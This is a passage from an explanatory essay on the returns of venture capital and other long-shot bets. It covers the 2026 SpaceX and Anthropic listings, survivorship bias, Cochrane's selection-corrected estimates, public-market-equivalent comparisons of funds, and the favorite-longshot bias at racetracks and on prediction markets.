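The data don't determine the exponent that precisely. In Correlation's figures, 35% of financings returned at least 1x, 10% returned at least 5x, and 4% returned at least 10x. A power law through the 1x and 10x points has an exponent of 1.94, while one through the 5x and 10x points has an exponent of 2.32. Rounding accounts for some of the gap, but the two estimates fall on opposite sides of 2, and a power law has a finite average only when its exponent is above 2. An investor can therefore have a decent estimate of the chance of a 10x return but almost no idea of the average return, if that average includes the rarest wins.

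### SpaceX and Anthropic

All of these records end by 2019, and the largest wins in the history of venture capital came in 2026. The rocket company SpaceX listed in June at $135 a share. Anthropic, which develops the AI model Claude, listed in November at $83.

Founders Fund, which Thiel co-founded, held the best-known winning stake in SpaceX. It first invested in 2008, when SpaceX was close to bankruptcy. Elon Musk once gave the company less than a 10% chance of surviving (Quiroz-Gutierrez 2026, *SpaceX went from three consecutive rocket explosions and near-bankruptcy in 2008*). The first investment was $20M (Garfinkle 2026, *Founders Fund, Andreessen Horowitz, Valor, and the biggest VC winners*). The firm invested about $600M over nearly 20 years, and at the listing price its stake was worth more than $50B, or roughly 80x (Dina 2026, *Founders Fund's SpaceX stake is now worth over $50bn*).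 Only about 3% of the money went in at the start, so the 80x return combines one very risky investment with many later, safer ones.

Other funds invested all or most of their money later. DFJ Growth started with $10M in 2009 and eventually invested more than $800M. Its stake was worth at least $35B, about 44x, according to 鲍 in *史上最大IPO”造就“史上最赚钱VC投资*, an article on a Chinese financial news site. Sequoia first bought in 2019 and made about 10x on roughly $2B. Andreessen Horowitz first bought in 2023, when SpaceX was already worth $137B, so it could make at most about 13x at the listing price, before dilution.

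The entry price mattered as much at Anthropic. Forge Global, a marketplace for private shares, lists the price investors paid in each round on its *Anthropic stock* page. These prices appear to predate a ten-for-one share split, so the table adjusts for it.

| Round | Valuation | Multiple at the $83 offer price |
|---|---|---|
| Series C, May 2023 | $4.55B | 74x |
| Series D, October 2023 | $14.55B | 28x |
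| Series E, March 2025 | $61.5B | 15x |
| Series F, September 2025 | $183B | 6x |
| Series G, February 2026 | $380B | 3x |
| Series H, May 2026 | $965B | 1.4x |

The 15x for Series E matches the return that *How Three Investors Turned Early Anthropic Bets Into a 15x IPO Windfall* (Faisal, 2026) reports for Notable Capital, which invested in that round at the highest valuation it had paid in 25 years.

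Early Anthropic investors lost far more to dilution than the half that a typical seed investor loses. The company's valuation rose about 330-fold between its Series C and its listing, to $1.5T, but its share price rose only 74-fold. The percentage stake of a Series C investor who bought no more shares therefore shrank to about 22% of its original size.

The venture firm Sound Ventures invested $35M in Anthropic's Series C and about $400M in later rounds. By the time Anthropic listed, the combined stake was worth about $7B, or 16x the money invested, according to John (2026), in *Sound Ventures turned $435 million into a $7 billion Anthropic stake*. At a 74x return, the Series C investment would account for about $2.6B of that. So 8% of the money would have produced more than a third of the value, and the rest would have returned about 11x.

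Most of these buyers must have thought that success was likely and accepted a smaller multiple in return. Someone who bought at the $61.5B valuation and gave Anthropic a 3% chance would have needed it to reach more than $2T just to break even on average, ignoring dilution. For a 50x return, a Series H buyer would have needed Anthropic to be worth $48T. Menlo Ventures' 2023 investment was closer to a long shot. Menlo bought at a valuation of over $4B, when Anthropic had no revenue, according to Huxiu's *Anthropic早期投资人马特·墨菲复盘零收入阶段投资，称多数大模型实验室难有好结局* (2026), a Chinese summary of a podcast interview with a Menlo partner. Menlo then raised a special fund of more than $500M to invest again at an $18B valuation. At the offer price, its stake was worth about $25B, according to Dina's *Anthropic IPO leaves Menlo and Lightspeed with $25bn stakes each* (2026).

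Few firms shared in these gains. *SpaceX is about to make history* (Gerut, 2026) cites a PitchBook estimate that 3,500 to 4,000 venture investors make at least two deals a year, and that about 700 of them held shares in SpaceX, Anthropic or OpenAI. Anthropic alone had more than 400 venture investors, according to *Here’s who’s getting the richest from Anthropic’s $81 billion IPO* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), but most of them did not make a large multiple. *Is Anthropic's IPO a boom or a bust?* (Terrats, 2026) names only Spark Capital, Factorial Funds, Sound and Menlo as holding stakes worth more than 10x their cost. The list omits Notable, which made 15x, but probably few others, since anyone who invested mainly from Series F onwards made 6x or less.

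The listings barely change the hit rate, because they add only two companies to records of thousands, but they greatly raise the average return. Venture-backed companies had brought about $1.5T of value to the stock market since 2015, by Gerut's account, and SpaceX added roughly as much in one day.

None of these multiples is final until the funds sell. Up to 797.6 million SpaceX shares cannot be sold until December 8, according to Phillips (2026), in *Anthropic Just Finished Its First Day as a Public Company*. Anthropic's shares opened at $111.50, fell below the $83 offer price within about a week, and then climbed as high as $123.20. SpaceX's shares traded between $104.83 and $225.64 from June to mid-November. Over that period, Founders Fund's 80x multiple would have ranged from 62x to 134x.

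## How does survivorship bias inflate the record of long-shot investing?

Survivorship bias is the error of judging a strategy only by the cases that lasted or succeeded, because the rest are not visible. Long-shot investing is especially prone to it, since most of the bets fail and the few winners become famous.

Imagine 1,000 venture funds that each make 30 equal bets with a 1% chance of returning 50x. The expected value is 0.5x, so anyone who invested equally in every fund would lose about half their money, but individual funds' results would vary widely.

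| Hits at 50x in 30 bets | Funds out of 1,000 | Fund's multiple |
|---|---|---|
| none | 740 | 0x |
| one | 224 | 1.7x |
| two | 33 | 3.3x |
| three or more | 3 | 5x or more |

About 260 funds make a profit, and 36 return at least 3.3x. Those 36 return 3.5x on average, and about 7% of their bets paid 50x, seven times the true rate. Anyone who hears only from their managers will conclude that the strategy works, even if the managers report their results honestly. But if each of them raised another fund and invested it the same way, they could expect to get back 50 cents on the dollar.

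### Where the failures go

A private company has no daily share price, so outsiders learn what it is worth when it raises money, finds a buyer or lists on an exchange. A struggling company may do none of these for years before it closes. Cochrane (2005), in *The risk and return of venture capital*, followed about 16,600 American financing rounds from 1987 to June 2000. The database recorded only 9% of the rounds as being in companies that had gone out of business, and 45.5% as being in companies that were still private. He suspected that some of these private companies were "living dead", with nothing left for their investors. He could calculate a return for only 22% of the rounds, all in companies that had listed or found a buyer.

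The way databases are compiled leaves out more failures. VentureOne, the one Cochrane used, added a company only once it had raised money from a venture firm managing at least $20M, so it left out startups that failed before then. Researchers who checked it against 143 financings they knew in detail found that up to 15% of rounds were missing, and that it was more likely to include a round's valuation if the company later went public. Missing rounds can also make winners look better. Cochrane's edition had only the first of Yahoo's venture rounds, so later investors' money looked like profit for the earliest ones.

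Whole funds also disappear from the record. In the example, the 740 managers who returned nothing would struggle to raise a second fund, so a list of firms on their second fund might contain only the other 260, whose first funds averaged 1.9x. Complete records from one venture firm don't solve this. Paul Gompers and Josh Lerner studied every investment a single firm had made, including the failures, but that firm had survived long enough to be studied.

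### Old prices on unsold stakes

A failing company can also stay in the record at the price from its last successful funding round. Until a fund sells a stake, it reports an estimated value, called a mark, which is often based on the company's latest round. When a company is doing well, it raises money at a higher price and the mark goes up. A company in trouble puts off raising money at a lower price, so the old mark stays. The finance professor Jay Ritter says this inflates funds' overall returns, according to 鲍 in *三家AI公司估值超5万亿美元*, a Chinese article on the concentration of venture returns.

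Suppose a fund invests $1M in each of ten companies. Two raise new money at four times the price the fund paid, one shuts down, and seven raise nothing. The fund reports $8M for the first two and $7M for the seven, a multiple of 1.5x. If the seven are really worth 41 cents on the dollar, the multiple is 1.1x.

Some buyers actually pay that 41 cents. *Megadeals took 87.5% of US venture dollars in the first half* (Dina, 2026) reports that shares in companies that last raised money in 2021, near the peak of the last boom, sell at a 59.1% discount on the secondary market. Some of that discount may be due to the shares being hard to resell, so it probably overstates how inflated the marks are.

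Exits test paper valuations, but *The cracks in venture are beginning to show* (Garfinkle, 2026) reports that there have been few. In the third quarter of 2026, 10 of 15 unicorn exits were below the company's last private valuation, according to EconoTimes' *Most Unicorn Exit Valuations Were Below Latest Private Financing Valuations* (2026). Those private valuations exclude the money raised in the last round, so the shortfall against the full valuations would be larger. Many other unicorns can no longer raise money at their old valuations (The Business Times, *Zombie unicorns are haunting Silicon Valley*, 2026). Before Anthropic listed, 鲍's article valued all unlisted unicorns at $5.3 trillion, based on the prices of their last rounds.

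Recent funds' results are mostly estimated values of investments they haven't sold. Of the funds started in the past nine years, only those from 2017 have a median fund that has paid out significant cash, according to Carta's *Should investors be concerned about 2021 venture funds?* Newcomer (2026), who obtained the results of venture funds backed by the University of Texas's investment company, warns that the recent funds' returns would drop substantially if the market fell.

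### How to estimate returns nobody saw

Companies are more likely to list, find a buyer or raise money after their value has risen, so the returns investors can observe are higher than the returns they should expect. Cochrane accounted for this when he estimated the returns of all the companies, including those that never got a new price.

In his extreme example, every company lists as soon as it is worth ten times what investors paid. Every measured return is then 10x, whether half of all companies get that far or one in a thousand, so the returns reflect only the rule for listing. To find out how companies really perform, we need to know how many list and how long they take. If 10% list in the first year, then 10% of all companies grew tenfold within a year.

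We can distinguish typical growth from luck by how many companies go public in later years. Typical growth builds up in proportion to time, but the spread of outcomes widens only with the square root of time. If companies go public because most of them grow steadily, nearly all will do so within a few years, but if they go public because a few get lucky, the total will rise slowly.

Cochrane illustrates this with rough figures from his data, using log returns. A log return is the natural logarithm of the multiple, so 2.7x is about 100%, 1x is zero, and a loss is negative. He assumes that companies exit once they reach 2.7x and 10% of them do so in the first year. Many combinations of typical growth and spread would produce that 10%, but they would produce very different results in the second year.

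| Mean log return per year | Standard deviation | Share exited by the end of year two |
|---|---|---|
| 87% | 10% | nearly all |
| 0% | 78% | 18% |
| −64% | 128% | 10% |

In the data, about 10% of companies exited each year at first, and more than 80% were still private after two years. Only the middle row fits. The bottom row fails for a second reason, which is that too many companies would go out of business. If 1% failed in the first year, about 10% would have failed by the end of the second and 22% by the end of the third, whereas the data show roughly 1% a year. (Cochrane prints 32% and 45%, apparently because of a slip in the arithmetic, but the conclusion is the same.)

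In his full estimate, he drops the fixed threshold and assumes that a company's chance of an exit rises smoothly with its value, while its chance of failure rises as its value falls towards zero. He then searches for the growth rate, spread and exit chances that make the recorded exits, returns and failures most likely.

There is direct evidence that the measured returns come from a selected group. Companies that exited after one to two years had an average log return of 104%, and those that took more than five years had 97%. Log returns normally add up over time, so an investment held five times as long should have about five times the log return. The average didn't grow here because the companies that did well kept leaving the pool.

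### What the correction changes

Cochrane also estimates alpha, the part of an investment's return that its exposure to the stock market doesn't explain. Every figure drops sharply once he corrects for selection.

| | Companies that listed or were sold | All companies, after correction |
|---|---|---|
| Average return | 698% | 59% |
| Mean log return | 108% | 15% |
| Standard deviation of returns | 3,282% | 107% |
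| Alpha | 462% | 32% |

The two columns aren't quite comparable because the left shows total returns from investment to exit, however long that took, and the right shows annual returns. When Cochrane converts each log return on the left to an annual rate, the average is 72%, so correcting for selection lowers it from 72% to 15%. The same conversion is useless for ordinary returns because a few quick gains push the annualized average to 3.7 billion percent. An investment that doubles in two weeks, for example, has an annual return of more than a billion percent.

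### A high average with a poor typical result

After the correction for survivorship bias, the mean log return was 15% a year, about the same as the S&P 500's over the same period. The average return was higher, at 59%, because a few very large gains raise the average without changing the typical result.

NBER's *How High are VC Returns?* (2001), a summary of an earlier version of Cochrane's paper, gives the example of an investment with an even chance of doubling or halving. A dollar becomes $2 or 50 cents, so the average return is 25%. The log returns are +69% and −69%, which average zero. If this repeats every year for ten years, the average result is 9.3x, but the median investor only gets the dollar back, and 17% do better than the average. About 38% end up with a quarter of their money or less.

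Cochrane assumes that company values are lognormal, so their log returns follow the usual bell curve. If the mean log return is μ and the standard deviation is σ, then

median multiple = e^μ

average multiple = e^(μ + σ²/2)

With his estimates of μ = 0.15 and σ = 0.89, the median company is worth 1.16x its starting value after a year and the average company 1.73x, a 73% return. His 59% figure comes from the same estimate, but it is four times the average quarterly return, without compounding. The spread adds σ²/2, or 0.40, to the exponent for the average, more than twice the 0.15 from typical growth. For the S&P 500, with a standard deviation of about 15%, it adds only 0.01.

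The gap is wider for companies raising their fourth round of venture money. Their mean log return was −0.8% a year with a standard deviation of 99%, so the median investment lost about 1% in a year while the average one gained 62%. An investor would have to own a great many of these companies to expect something close to the average, and should expect roughly the median result from owning just one.

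AngelList's data contained more very large returns than a lognormal allows, so the true average may depend even more on a few companies.

### Why the corrected returns are still high

A 59% average return and a 32% alpha are still very high, and Cochrane tested them in several ways. Forcing the alpha to zero made the estimate fit the data far worse, mainly because it predicted many more failures than the database recorded. Using only data from before 1997, which removes most of the internet boom, lowered the average return to 46%. He also found similar alphas in the smallest companies on the Nasdaq stock exchange, averaging 53% for those with a market value below $2M, so high averages with very wide spreads are not unique to venture capital.

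Cochrane rejects a zero alpha mainly because the database shows fewer failures than a zero alpha would imply. This is the weakest part of his case, because one would expect such a database to miss failures. To address this, he treated every company still private in June 2000 as having failed that day, and the average return was still 58%.

That test is weaker than it sounds because the 58% average measures growth in company values without subtracting what investors lose when a company closes. Cochrane found this loss negligible, but he checked it only for his main estimate, in which 9% of investments fail, after losing about nine-tenths of their value. In the harsher test, 58% of investments fail, some while still worth as much as investors paid. If those investors got nothing, the true average would be much lower.

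Later results also make 59% a year hard to accept as a general figure. Correlation Ventures' mix of financings, which Levine used for his average fund, returned about twice the money before fees. Doubling money in a year and a half is a 59% annual return, but investors usually wait several times that long. Cochrane's data stopped just after the Nasdaq began to crash, and he warned that the average might fall once the data included the failures that followed.

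His estimate of typical growth also depends on the details of the method. An earlier version, *The Risk and Return of Venture Capital*, put the mean log return at about 5% instead of 15%.

### Later estimates

Other researchers have corrected for selection with different methods and also found that it matters a great deal. Korteweg and Sorensen built a more general model for companies whose valuations appear only occasionally, and more often when the companies are doing well. Their correction also produced much lower alphas and higher estimates of risk. Michael Ewens updated Cochrane's method in 2009 and found an alpha of 27%, as *TechRank* (2022) reports. He also found that 60% of venture investments lost money, close to the 65% in Correlation's records.

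The largest update is *The New Risk and Return of Venture Capital* (2023), by Maréchal, Burguet and Mermoud. They used nearly 120,000 observations from 2010 to 2022, about six times as many as Cochrane used, and filled in missing valuations with machine learning. They estimated an average return of about 38% a year and the same alpha as Cochrane, 32%.

The matching alphas are less reassuring than they look because the two estimates describe different kinds of investment. Maréchal and his co-authors put the risk specific to each company at 40% a year, less than half of Cochrane's 86%. Under the lognormal formula, a spread of 40% adds only 0.08 to the exponent, so most of their 38% must come from fast growth at typical companies. That is hard to reconcile with records in which roughly half to two-thirds of investments lose money.

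One possible explanation is that the estimates of missing valuations are still too high. The paper reports a median error of less than 4%, but that error could be measured only for companies whose true valuation was known, and the companies that never disclosed one are probably worse. The data also end in 2022, when many companies still carried prices from the 2021 boom.

The corrected estimates also describe returns before fees. In *Risk and Return in Private Equity*, a survey of the research, Korteweg notes that they look high next to what limited partners receive after fees, and that nobody has established whether fees explain the whole gap or whether differences in data and methods do. So the correction supports the claim that the average venture investment earned far more than the typical one and probably beat stocks before fees in the 1990s. It doesn't show that the same is true of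 the average fund today.

### Stories about winners

Most people learn about long shots from stories that nobody has corrected for selection. In *Success stories cause false beliefs about success*, Lifchits, Anderson and colleagues (2021) tested how much such stories change people's minds, even when readers know the examples were picked to make a point.

The researchers asked participants to bet on whether a college graduate or a college dropout was more likely to found a unicorn. One group first saw five graduates who had co-founded successful companies, another saw five dropouts who had done so, and a third saw no examples. Both sets of founders came from the same five companies (Facebook, Spotify, Twitter, Uber and WhatsApp), each of which had at least one graduate and one dropout among its founders. Participants earned a $1 bonus if the founder they chose turned out to have built a unicorn.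 The analysis covered only the 1,317 people who had correctly answered questions about the task, including one on how the researchers had chosen the examples.

The examples changed their bets anyway. Among people who saw graduates, 87% bet on the graduate, compared with 47% of those who saw no examples and 32% of those who saw dropouts. In the graduate group, 85% said they were at least fairly confident, as did 78% of the dropout group. Many gave reasons the researchers had never mentioned. Among those who gave an explanation, 85% of the graduate group explained why graduates do better, and 59% of the dropout group explained why dropouts do.

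The bets involved almost no money. The researchers set each founder's chance of success at 1 in 500, so the bonus was worth a fifth of a cent on average. People who had no other information may also have used the examples as a tiebreaker, which could explain their bets but not their confidence. Investors with real money at stake might be more careful, but they also hear stories that are much longer and more persuasive than a table of five names.

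Success stories can mislead by leaving out the failures and by including only some of the successes. Lifchits and colleagues illustrate this with a made-up population in which four of the five chosen successes share a trait, but only six of all 17 successes have it, and it is more common among the failures. An investor who reads that great founders are young, stubborn or college dropouts learns very little without knowing how many failed founders were the same.

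### Why survivors make risk look like skill

Survivorship bias also makes risky strategies look better than they are, as Jerker Denrell argued in *Vicarious Learning, Under-Sampling of Failure, and the Myths of Management* (2003). Risky practices produce both very good and very bad results, and the organizations with very bad results tend to disappear. Among those that remain, risk-taking is correlated with success, even if it has no effect on average performance.

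Survivorship bias can make long-shot investing look good even when it loses more money than cautious investing. Suppose 1,000 long-shot funds together lose half their money, though 260 of them make a profit. Another 1,000 funds invest cautiously, and each returns 0.9x, a loss of 10%. Someone who studied only the profitable funds would find that they all bet on long shots, and might advise the cautious managers to do the same.

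Krakovsky (2004), in an article for Stanford's business school, reports that Denrell thought of the problem at a seminar on people who had started several companies. The speaker said these founders were unusually persistent and good at winning support from skeptics. Denrell realized that someone would need the same qualities "in order to fail spectacularly", because a founder who gives up early or can't raise money doesn't lose much. He also noticed that people call the same decision visionary when it works and reckless when it doesn't, so data on failures isn't enough if the outcome affects how people describe the decision.

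Denrell asked some experts on best practices whether they had studied failures, and they said they hadn't, because they were interested in success. For long shots, the failures are most of the evidence. The 36 best funds in the example have about 75 hits between them, but an investor can't learn from those hits alone that the true rate is 1%. They would also have to count the bets that all 1,000 funds made, including the 740 funds that returned nothing.

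## Do long shots make money after costs, in venture capital and elsewhere?

Since the 1980s, the average venture fund has roughly kept up with the stock market after fees, and the median fund has fallen well short of it. Some other long shots, such as bets on horses at long odds and cheap contracts on prediction markets, lose money on average because buyers pay too much for a small chance of a large win.

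### What the same money would have earned in shares

Neither a fund's multiple nor its annual return shows what the money could have earned elsewhere. The public market equivalent, or PME, does. It imagines that the limited partners put every payment into a share index instead of the fund, and that they put everything the fund paid them into the same index:

PME = final value of the fund's payouts, reinvested in the index / final value of the payments, invested in the index

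A PME of 1.2 means the limited partners ended up with 20% more than they would have by investing in the index, and a PME of 0.8 means 20% less.

Suppose a limited partner pays $100 into a fund and receives $60 after five years and $140 after ten. The fund has doubled the money, a return of 8.7% a year. If the index earned 10% a year, the $60 reinvested in it would have grown to $97 by year ten, for a total of $237 including the $140. The $100 would have grown to $259 in the index, so the fund's public market equivalent (PME) is 237/259, or 0.91. If the index had earned only 5% a year, the same fund would have had a PME of 1.33.

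Kaplan and Schoar's *Private Equity Performance* (2005) gives two examples using actual S&P 500 returns. A fund that turned $50M into $100M between March 1997 and March 2000 earned 26% a year but had a PME of 0.97, because the same money in the index would have grown to $103.5M. A fund that took in $50M in March 2000 and returned $50M in March 2003 had a PME of 1.69, because the same money in the index would have shrunk to $29.5M. A PME above 1 therefore doesn't mean that investors made money.

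The PME also treats a venture fund as no riskier than the index. If startups rise and fall more sharply than listed shares, some of the fund's gain in a good decade is only a reward for taking more market risk. *How Do Private Equity Investments Perform Compared to Public Equity?* (Harris, Jenkinson and Kaplan, 2015) tested this by comparing venture funds with index investments made partly with borrowed money, which moved one and a half times or twice as much as the market. The average PME barely changed, from 1.23 against the ordinary index to 1.21 and 1.27 against the two riskier ones.

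### The average fund and the typical fund

Kaplan and Schoar had cash flows for 577 venture funds, most of them started before 1995, that had sold nearly all their investments. Harris and his co-authors had cash flows up to June 2014 for 1,085 North American funds started between 1984 and 2010. Harris and his co-authors' figures came from the records of nearly 300 institutional investors, so a manager with bad results couldn't leave them out. All the PMEs in the table are net of fees and carried interest.

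| Venture funds | Mean PME | Median PME |
|---|---|---|
| Kaplan and Schoar, each fund counted equally | 0.96 | 0.66 |
| Kaplan and Schoar, weighted by fund size | 1.21 | 0.92 |
| Harris and colleagues, each fund counted equally | 1.23 | 0.87 |
| Harris and colleagues, weighted by fund size | 1.13 | |
| Funds started 1984–1989 (average of yearly figures) | 0.89 | 0.76 |
| Funds started 1990–1999 (average of yearly figures) | 2.05 | 1.26 |
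| Funds started 2000–2009 (average of yearly figures) | 0.96 | 0.81 |

The median is below the mean in every row that has both. In Kaplan and Schoar's data, a quarter of the funds had a PME of 0.43 or less, so their investors ended up with less than half of what they would have had from investing in the index. Weighting by size raises the average because the larger funds of the 1990s did better than the smaller ones of the 1980s.

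The older figures, which Kaplan and Schoar took from the database Venture Economics, are probably too low. *Private equity performance*, by Harris, Jenkinson and Kaplan, later compared several databases and found lower returns in Venture Economics than in the others. Kaplan and Schoar had expected their figures to be too high, because about half of the funds in the database had reported no results and they thought poor performers were the least likely to report.

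Kaplan and Schoar estimated that adding back the managers' fees and carried interest would raise a fund's PME by at least 13%, which takes their average venture fund from 0.96 to about 1.08. On average, the managers bought companies that beat the index, but their charges used up the whole advantage.

The average of 1.23 in the newer data comes largely from a few years. Based on yearly figures from Harris and colleagues, the 174 funds started from 1994 to 1998 had an average PME of about 2.5, because they held young companies when the internet boom made them easy to sell. The other 911 funds averaged just under 1. Among them, funds started in 1999 and 2000, the two years with the most funds in the data, averaged 0.83 and 0.75. An investor can't fairly exclude the best years, just as a fund can't exclude its best company, but the 174 earlier funds all sold into the same boom, so their results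 are closer to one piece of luck than to 174 separate successes.

The average fund beat the index by 2.07% a year, but the median fund trailed it by 2.93%, and the average weighted by money committed was ahead by only 0.47%. The weighted average is the best guide to what limited partners earned as a group, and it is a small premium for locking money up for a decade. European funds did worse, with an average PME of about 0.95 in a small sample of 87 funds and 0.80 among those started in the 2000s.

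In 2012, the Ewing Marion Kauffman Foundation published *We Have Met the Enemy … and He is Us*, a study of its endowment's investments in nearly 100 venture funds over 20 years, including some from the most sought-after firms. Only 20 of the funds had beaten a public market equivalent by more than 3% a year, and half of those had begun investing before 1995. Another 62 had failed to beat public markets after fees and carried interest, according to *The 'Enemy' Report*, a commentary on the study. The median fund therefore failed to beat the index, as in the academic data. In its summary of the study, the foundation also concluded that public markets had outperformed the average venture fund over the previous decade.

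The Kauffman Foundation's portfolio is weaker evidence than data on 1,085 funds, and its staff may have chosen badly. But Kauffman could invest with firms that turn many investors away, and its results were still poor.

### Why the top quarter changes the answer

A manager who quotes top-quartile returns and a critic who quotes the median can both be right about the same funds. Harris and his co-authors sorted the funds started in each year from 1994 to 2010 into four equal groups by PME. The top quarter averaged 3.29 and the bottom quarter 0.45. An investor who put equal sums into all four groups would have had a PME of 1.46, though this average weights each year equally and fewer funds started in the mid-1990s than in later years. Without the top quarter, the PME would have been 0.85.

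The same exercise on buyout funds, which mostly buy mature companies with borrowed money, gives 1.19 with the top quarter and 0.99 without it. Buyout funds rarely return many times their money, so missing the best ones reduces an investor's return much less than it does in venture. Venture fund returns are skewed because the returns of the companies they own are skewed, and the few funds with a very large winner raise the average for all of them.

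Whether the median or the mean is the better guide for a limited partner depends on how many funds it can get into. One that owns a single fund should expect something like the median, 0.87, while one that could spread its money over hundreds of funds would come close to the mean. An investor that misses only some of the best funds can still earn much less. If the top quarter of funds received 12.5% of its money instead of 25%, the PME in the example would drop from 1.46 to 1.15.

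Harris and his co-authors were unsure whether the mean or the median is the fairer standard for venture. If the best managers can be recognized in advance and turn most investors away, not every investor can get the average return. But they also cite Sensoy, Wang and Weisbach, who found that after 1998 no type of limited partner, including endowments, was better than the others at choosing or getting into the stronger venture funds. Whether the best managers repeat their success is a separate, disputed question. Investors can't choose to buy the top quartile, because nobody knows which funds are in it until the results are in.

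### The newest figures, in marks and in cash

The 2015 study left many questions open because the later funds had sold few of their investments. The median fund started in 2010 had turned only about 10% of its value into cash. More recent benchmarks cover venture's performance since then, but they also depend heavily on estimated values of unsold investments.

The largest American benchmark covers 2,816 venture funds. In *US Private Equity & Venture Capital Benchmark Commentary*, Sample, Carneal and Slotsky (2026) compare its annual returns, after fees and carried interest, with what the same cash flows would have earned in two stock indexes over periods ending on December 31, 2025.

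| Period | Venture funds | S&P 500 | Nasdaq |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 21.1% | 18.0% | 21.3% |
| 3 years | 8.7% | 22.8% | 31.1% |
| 5 years | 10.2% | 14.8% | 14.0% |
| 10 years | 14.9% | 15.0% | 17.8% |
| 15 years | 15.5% | 14.2% | 16.7% |
| 20 years | 12.9% | 11.3% | 13.7% |
| 25 years | 8.1% | 9.9% | 11.7% |

Venture funds beat the S&P 500 over three of the seven periods compared (one, 15 and 20 years) and trailed it over the other four. They trailed the Nasdaq over all seven. The Nasdaq is the closer match to venture funds, since technology companies make up about half of each. But it has also been one of the best indexes to own, and few investors in 2000 would have chosen it as their benchmark. Venture as a whole appears to have earned about as much as listed shares, though the result depends on the index and the starting date.

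The starting date especially affects the 25-year result. That period begins at the end of 2000, when funds still held many internet companies at high valuations that they would soon have to write off.

The 21.1% gain in 2025 mostly reflects higher valuations of companies the funds still held. At the end of that year, listed companies made up about 6% of the value of the funds' holdings, and the managers estimated the rest. Funds started in 2023 gained 50.5% in 2025, far too early for many of their companies to have been sold or gone public. During 2025, the managers collected $61B from limited partners and paid them $42B. At that rate of payment, it would take about 18 years to pay out the full $764B value they reported for their holdings.

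Some of the marks have since proved sound. Industrial companies in the benchmark rose 77.2% in 2025, and Sample and colleagues note that at least one of them, presumably SpaceX, went public in 2026. The benchmark stops before the SpaceX and Anthropic listings, so the 2026 figures should look better. Limited partners will receive those gains only when the funds can sell, which helps explain why PitchBook's *Market Insights* page describes record exit values alongside historically low payouts in the third quarter of 2026.

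Venture funds worldwide gained 20% in total over the five years to March 2026, compared with 27% for small listed companies, according to MSCI's *Private Capital Benchmarks Summary Q1 2026* (2026). MSCI is the index company that now runs the database Harris and his co-authors used. The venture funds' gain works out to under 4% a year, well below the 10.2% in the American benchmark. This is probably in part because MSCI's period begins three months later and so misses some of the boom of early 2021.

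The typical recent fund has done worse than these totals, which large funds dominate. For North American funds started since 2019, the median annual return was in single digits as of early 2026, according to PitchBook-NVCA. At the end of 2025, the median 2019 fund in Carta's records was worth 1.33x what its limited partners had paid in, counting both cash paid out and the estimated value of remaining holdings (*Q4 2025 VC Fund Performance*, 2026). A quarter of the 2019 funds were worth 1.02x or less, the best quarter at least 1.9x, and the best tenth at least 3.01x.

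Those limited partners paid in their money over several years, so their returns can't be compared exactly with returns on shares. But a dollar put into the S&P 500 at the end of 2020 had grown to about $1.96 five years later, slightly more than a 2019 fund needed to rank in the top quarter.

Hardly any of that 1.33x is cash. By the first quarter of 2026, fewer than half of the 2019 funds had paid out anything, according to Carta's *VC Fund Performance* (2026). Fewer than one in five of the 2017 and 2018 funds had returned all the money limited partners had put in. AngelList's *Fund Benchmarks* (2026), which draws on different funds, gives similar results. By July 2026, its median 2017 fund had paid out 34 cents per dollar and its median 2019 fund 15 cents. After about nine years, someone who had put $100 into the median 2017 fund had yet to get back $66 of it, although their statement showed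 a profit.

### Horses at long odds

Venture funds hold shares in companies that may earn money, but at a racetrack the winners' money comes from the losers and the track takes a cut, so the average bet has to lose. Racing is still useful for judging long shots because it offers millions of bets with known odds and results.

Snowberg and Wolfers (2010), in *Explaining the Favorite-Longshot Bias*, studied 5.6 million starts by individual horses in American races between 1992 and 2001. Betting the same amount on horses at random lost 23% on average. Betting on the favorite in every race lost 5.5%, and betting on horses at odds of 100/1 or longer lost 61%. Economists call this pattern the favorite-longshot bias, because bettors overvalue long shots relative to favorites.

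At 100/1, a winning $1 bet returns $101, so a horse needs to win about 1% of the time for the bet to break even. An average loss of 61% means it wins about 0.39% of the time, or one race in 260. The bet is bad because 100/1 pays too little for a horse that wins that rarely. At 260/1, the same horse would be a slightly good bet.

Two explanations fit the prices of simple bets equally well. Bettors may know the true chances and accept a worse return because they enjoy a gamble with a huge payoff, or they may overestimate small chances. To tell these apart, Snowberg and Wolfers used more complicated bets, such as the exacta, which requires naming the first two horses in order, and the trifecta, which requires the first three. They fitted each explanation to the simple bets and then tested how well it accounted for bettors' choices on the complicated ones. The explanation that bettors misjudge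 probabilities did better, as prospect theory would predict.

The distinction matters in practice because, while bettors who love risk get what they pay for, those who misjudge the odds would want to know that their 1% chance is really 0.39%.

The bias isn't universal, though. Snowberg and Wolfers cite a study by Busche and Hall that found no sign of it in 2,653 Hong Kong races, and a follow-up by Busche that found the same in another 2,690 races there and 1,738 in Japan. Long odds therefore don't always mean a bad price, and an investor has to check each market.

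### Cheap contracts on prediction markets

Prediction markets let people trade contracts that pay $1 if an event happens and nothing if it doesn't. A contract that costs 5 cents is a long shot that pays 20x, and it breaks even before fees if the event happens 5% of the time.

In *Makers and Takers*, Bürgi, Deng and Whelan (2026) analyzed more than 300,000 contracts on Kalshi, the first federally licensed prediction market in the United States. Prices were informative and became more accurate as a market approached its close. But cheap contracts won far less often than they needed to cover their cost and fees, while expensive ones won often enough to earn small profits. Contracts priced below 10 cents did worst, with very large average losses.

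Long shots can stay overpriced even when everyone could know about it, because professional traders have little reason to bet against them. Suppose a contract that pays $1 if it wins sells for 5 cents and really has a 2% chance of winning. Its buyer gets back 40 cents per dollar on average, a loss of 60%. A trader who takes the other side pays 95 cents for a 98% chance of $1. That trader gains about 3% on average, before fees, and loses the whole 95 cents one time in 50.

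Private companies are even harder to bet against. An investor who thinks a startup is worth half its latest valuation can decline to buy, but has no shares to borrow and sell short. The startup's price therefore depends on the investors most optimistic about it. That doesn't prove that startups are overpriced, but an excessive price can last as long as the company finds willing buyers.

Shares that resemble lottery tickets can also be overpriced. *Risk-Loving or Stupidity?* (2011), a post on the finance blog Falkenblog, links the losses on 100/1 horses with the very poor returns on highly volatile stocks and with lottery games where the tickets with the longest odds return the least. On this account, some investors buy volatile shares for the small chance of a fortune, pushing prices up until the average buyer does badly. Listed shares are easier to sell short than startups, but a short seller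 still risks losing far more than they can gain.

### Few winners and a good return

Skewed bets are not always overpriced. The stock market as a whole paid very well even though its returns are extremely skewed.

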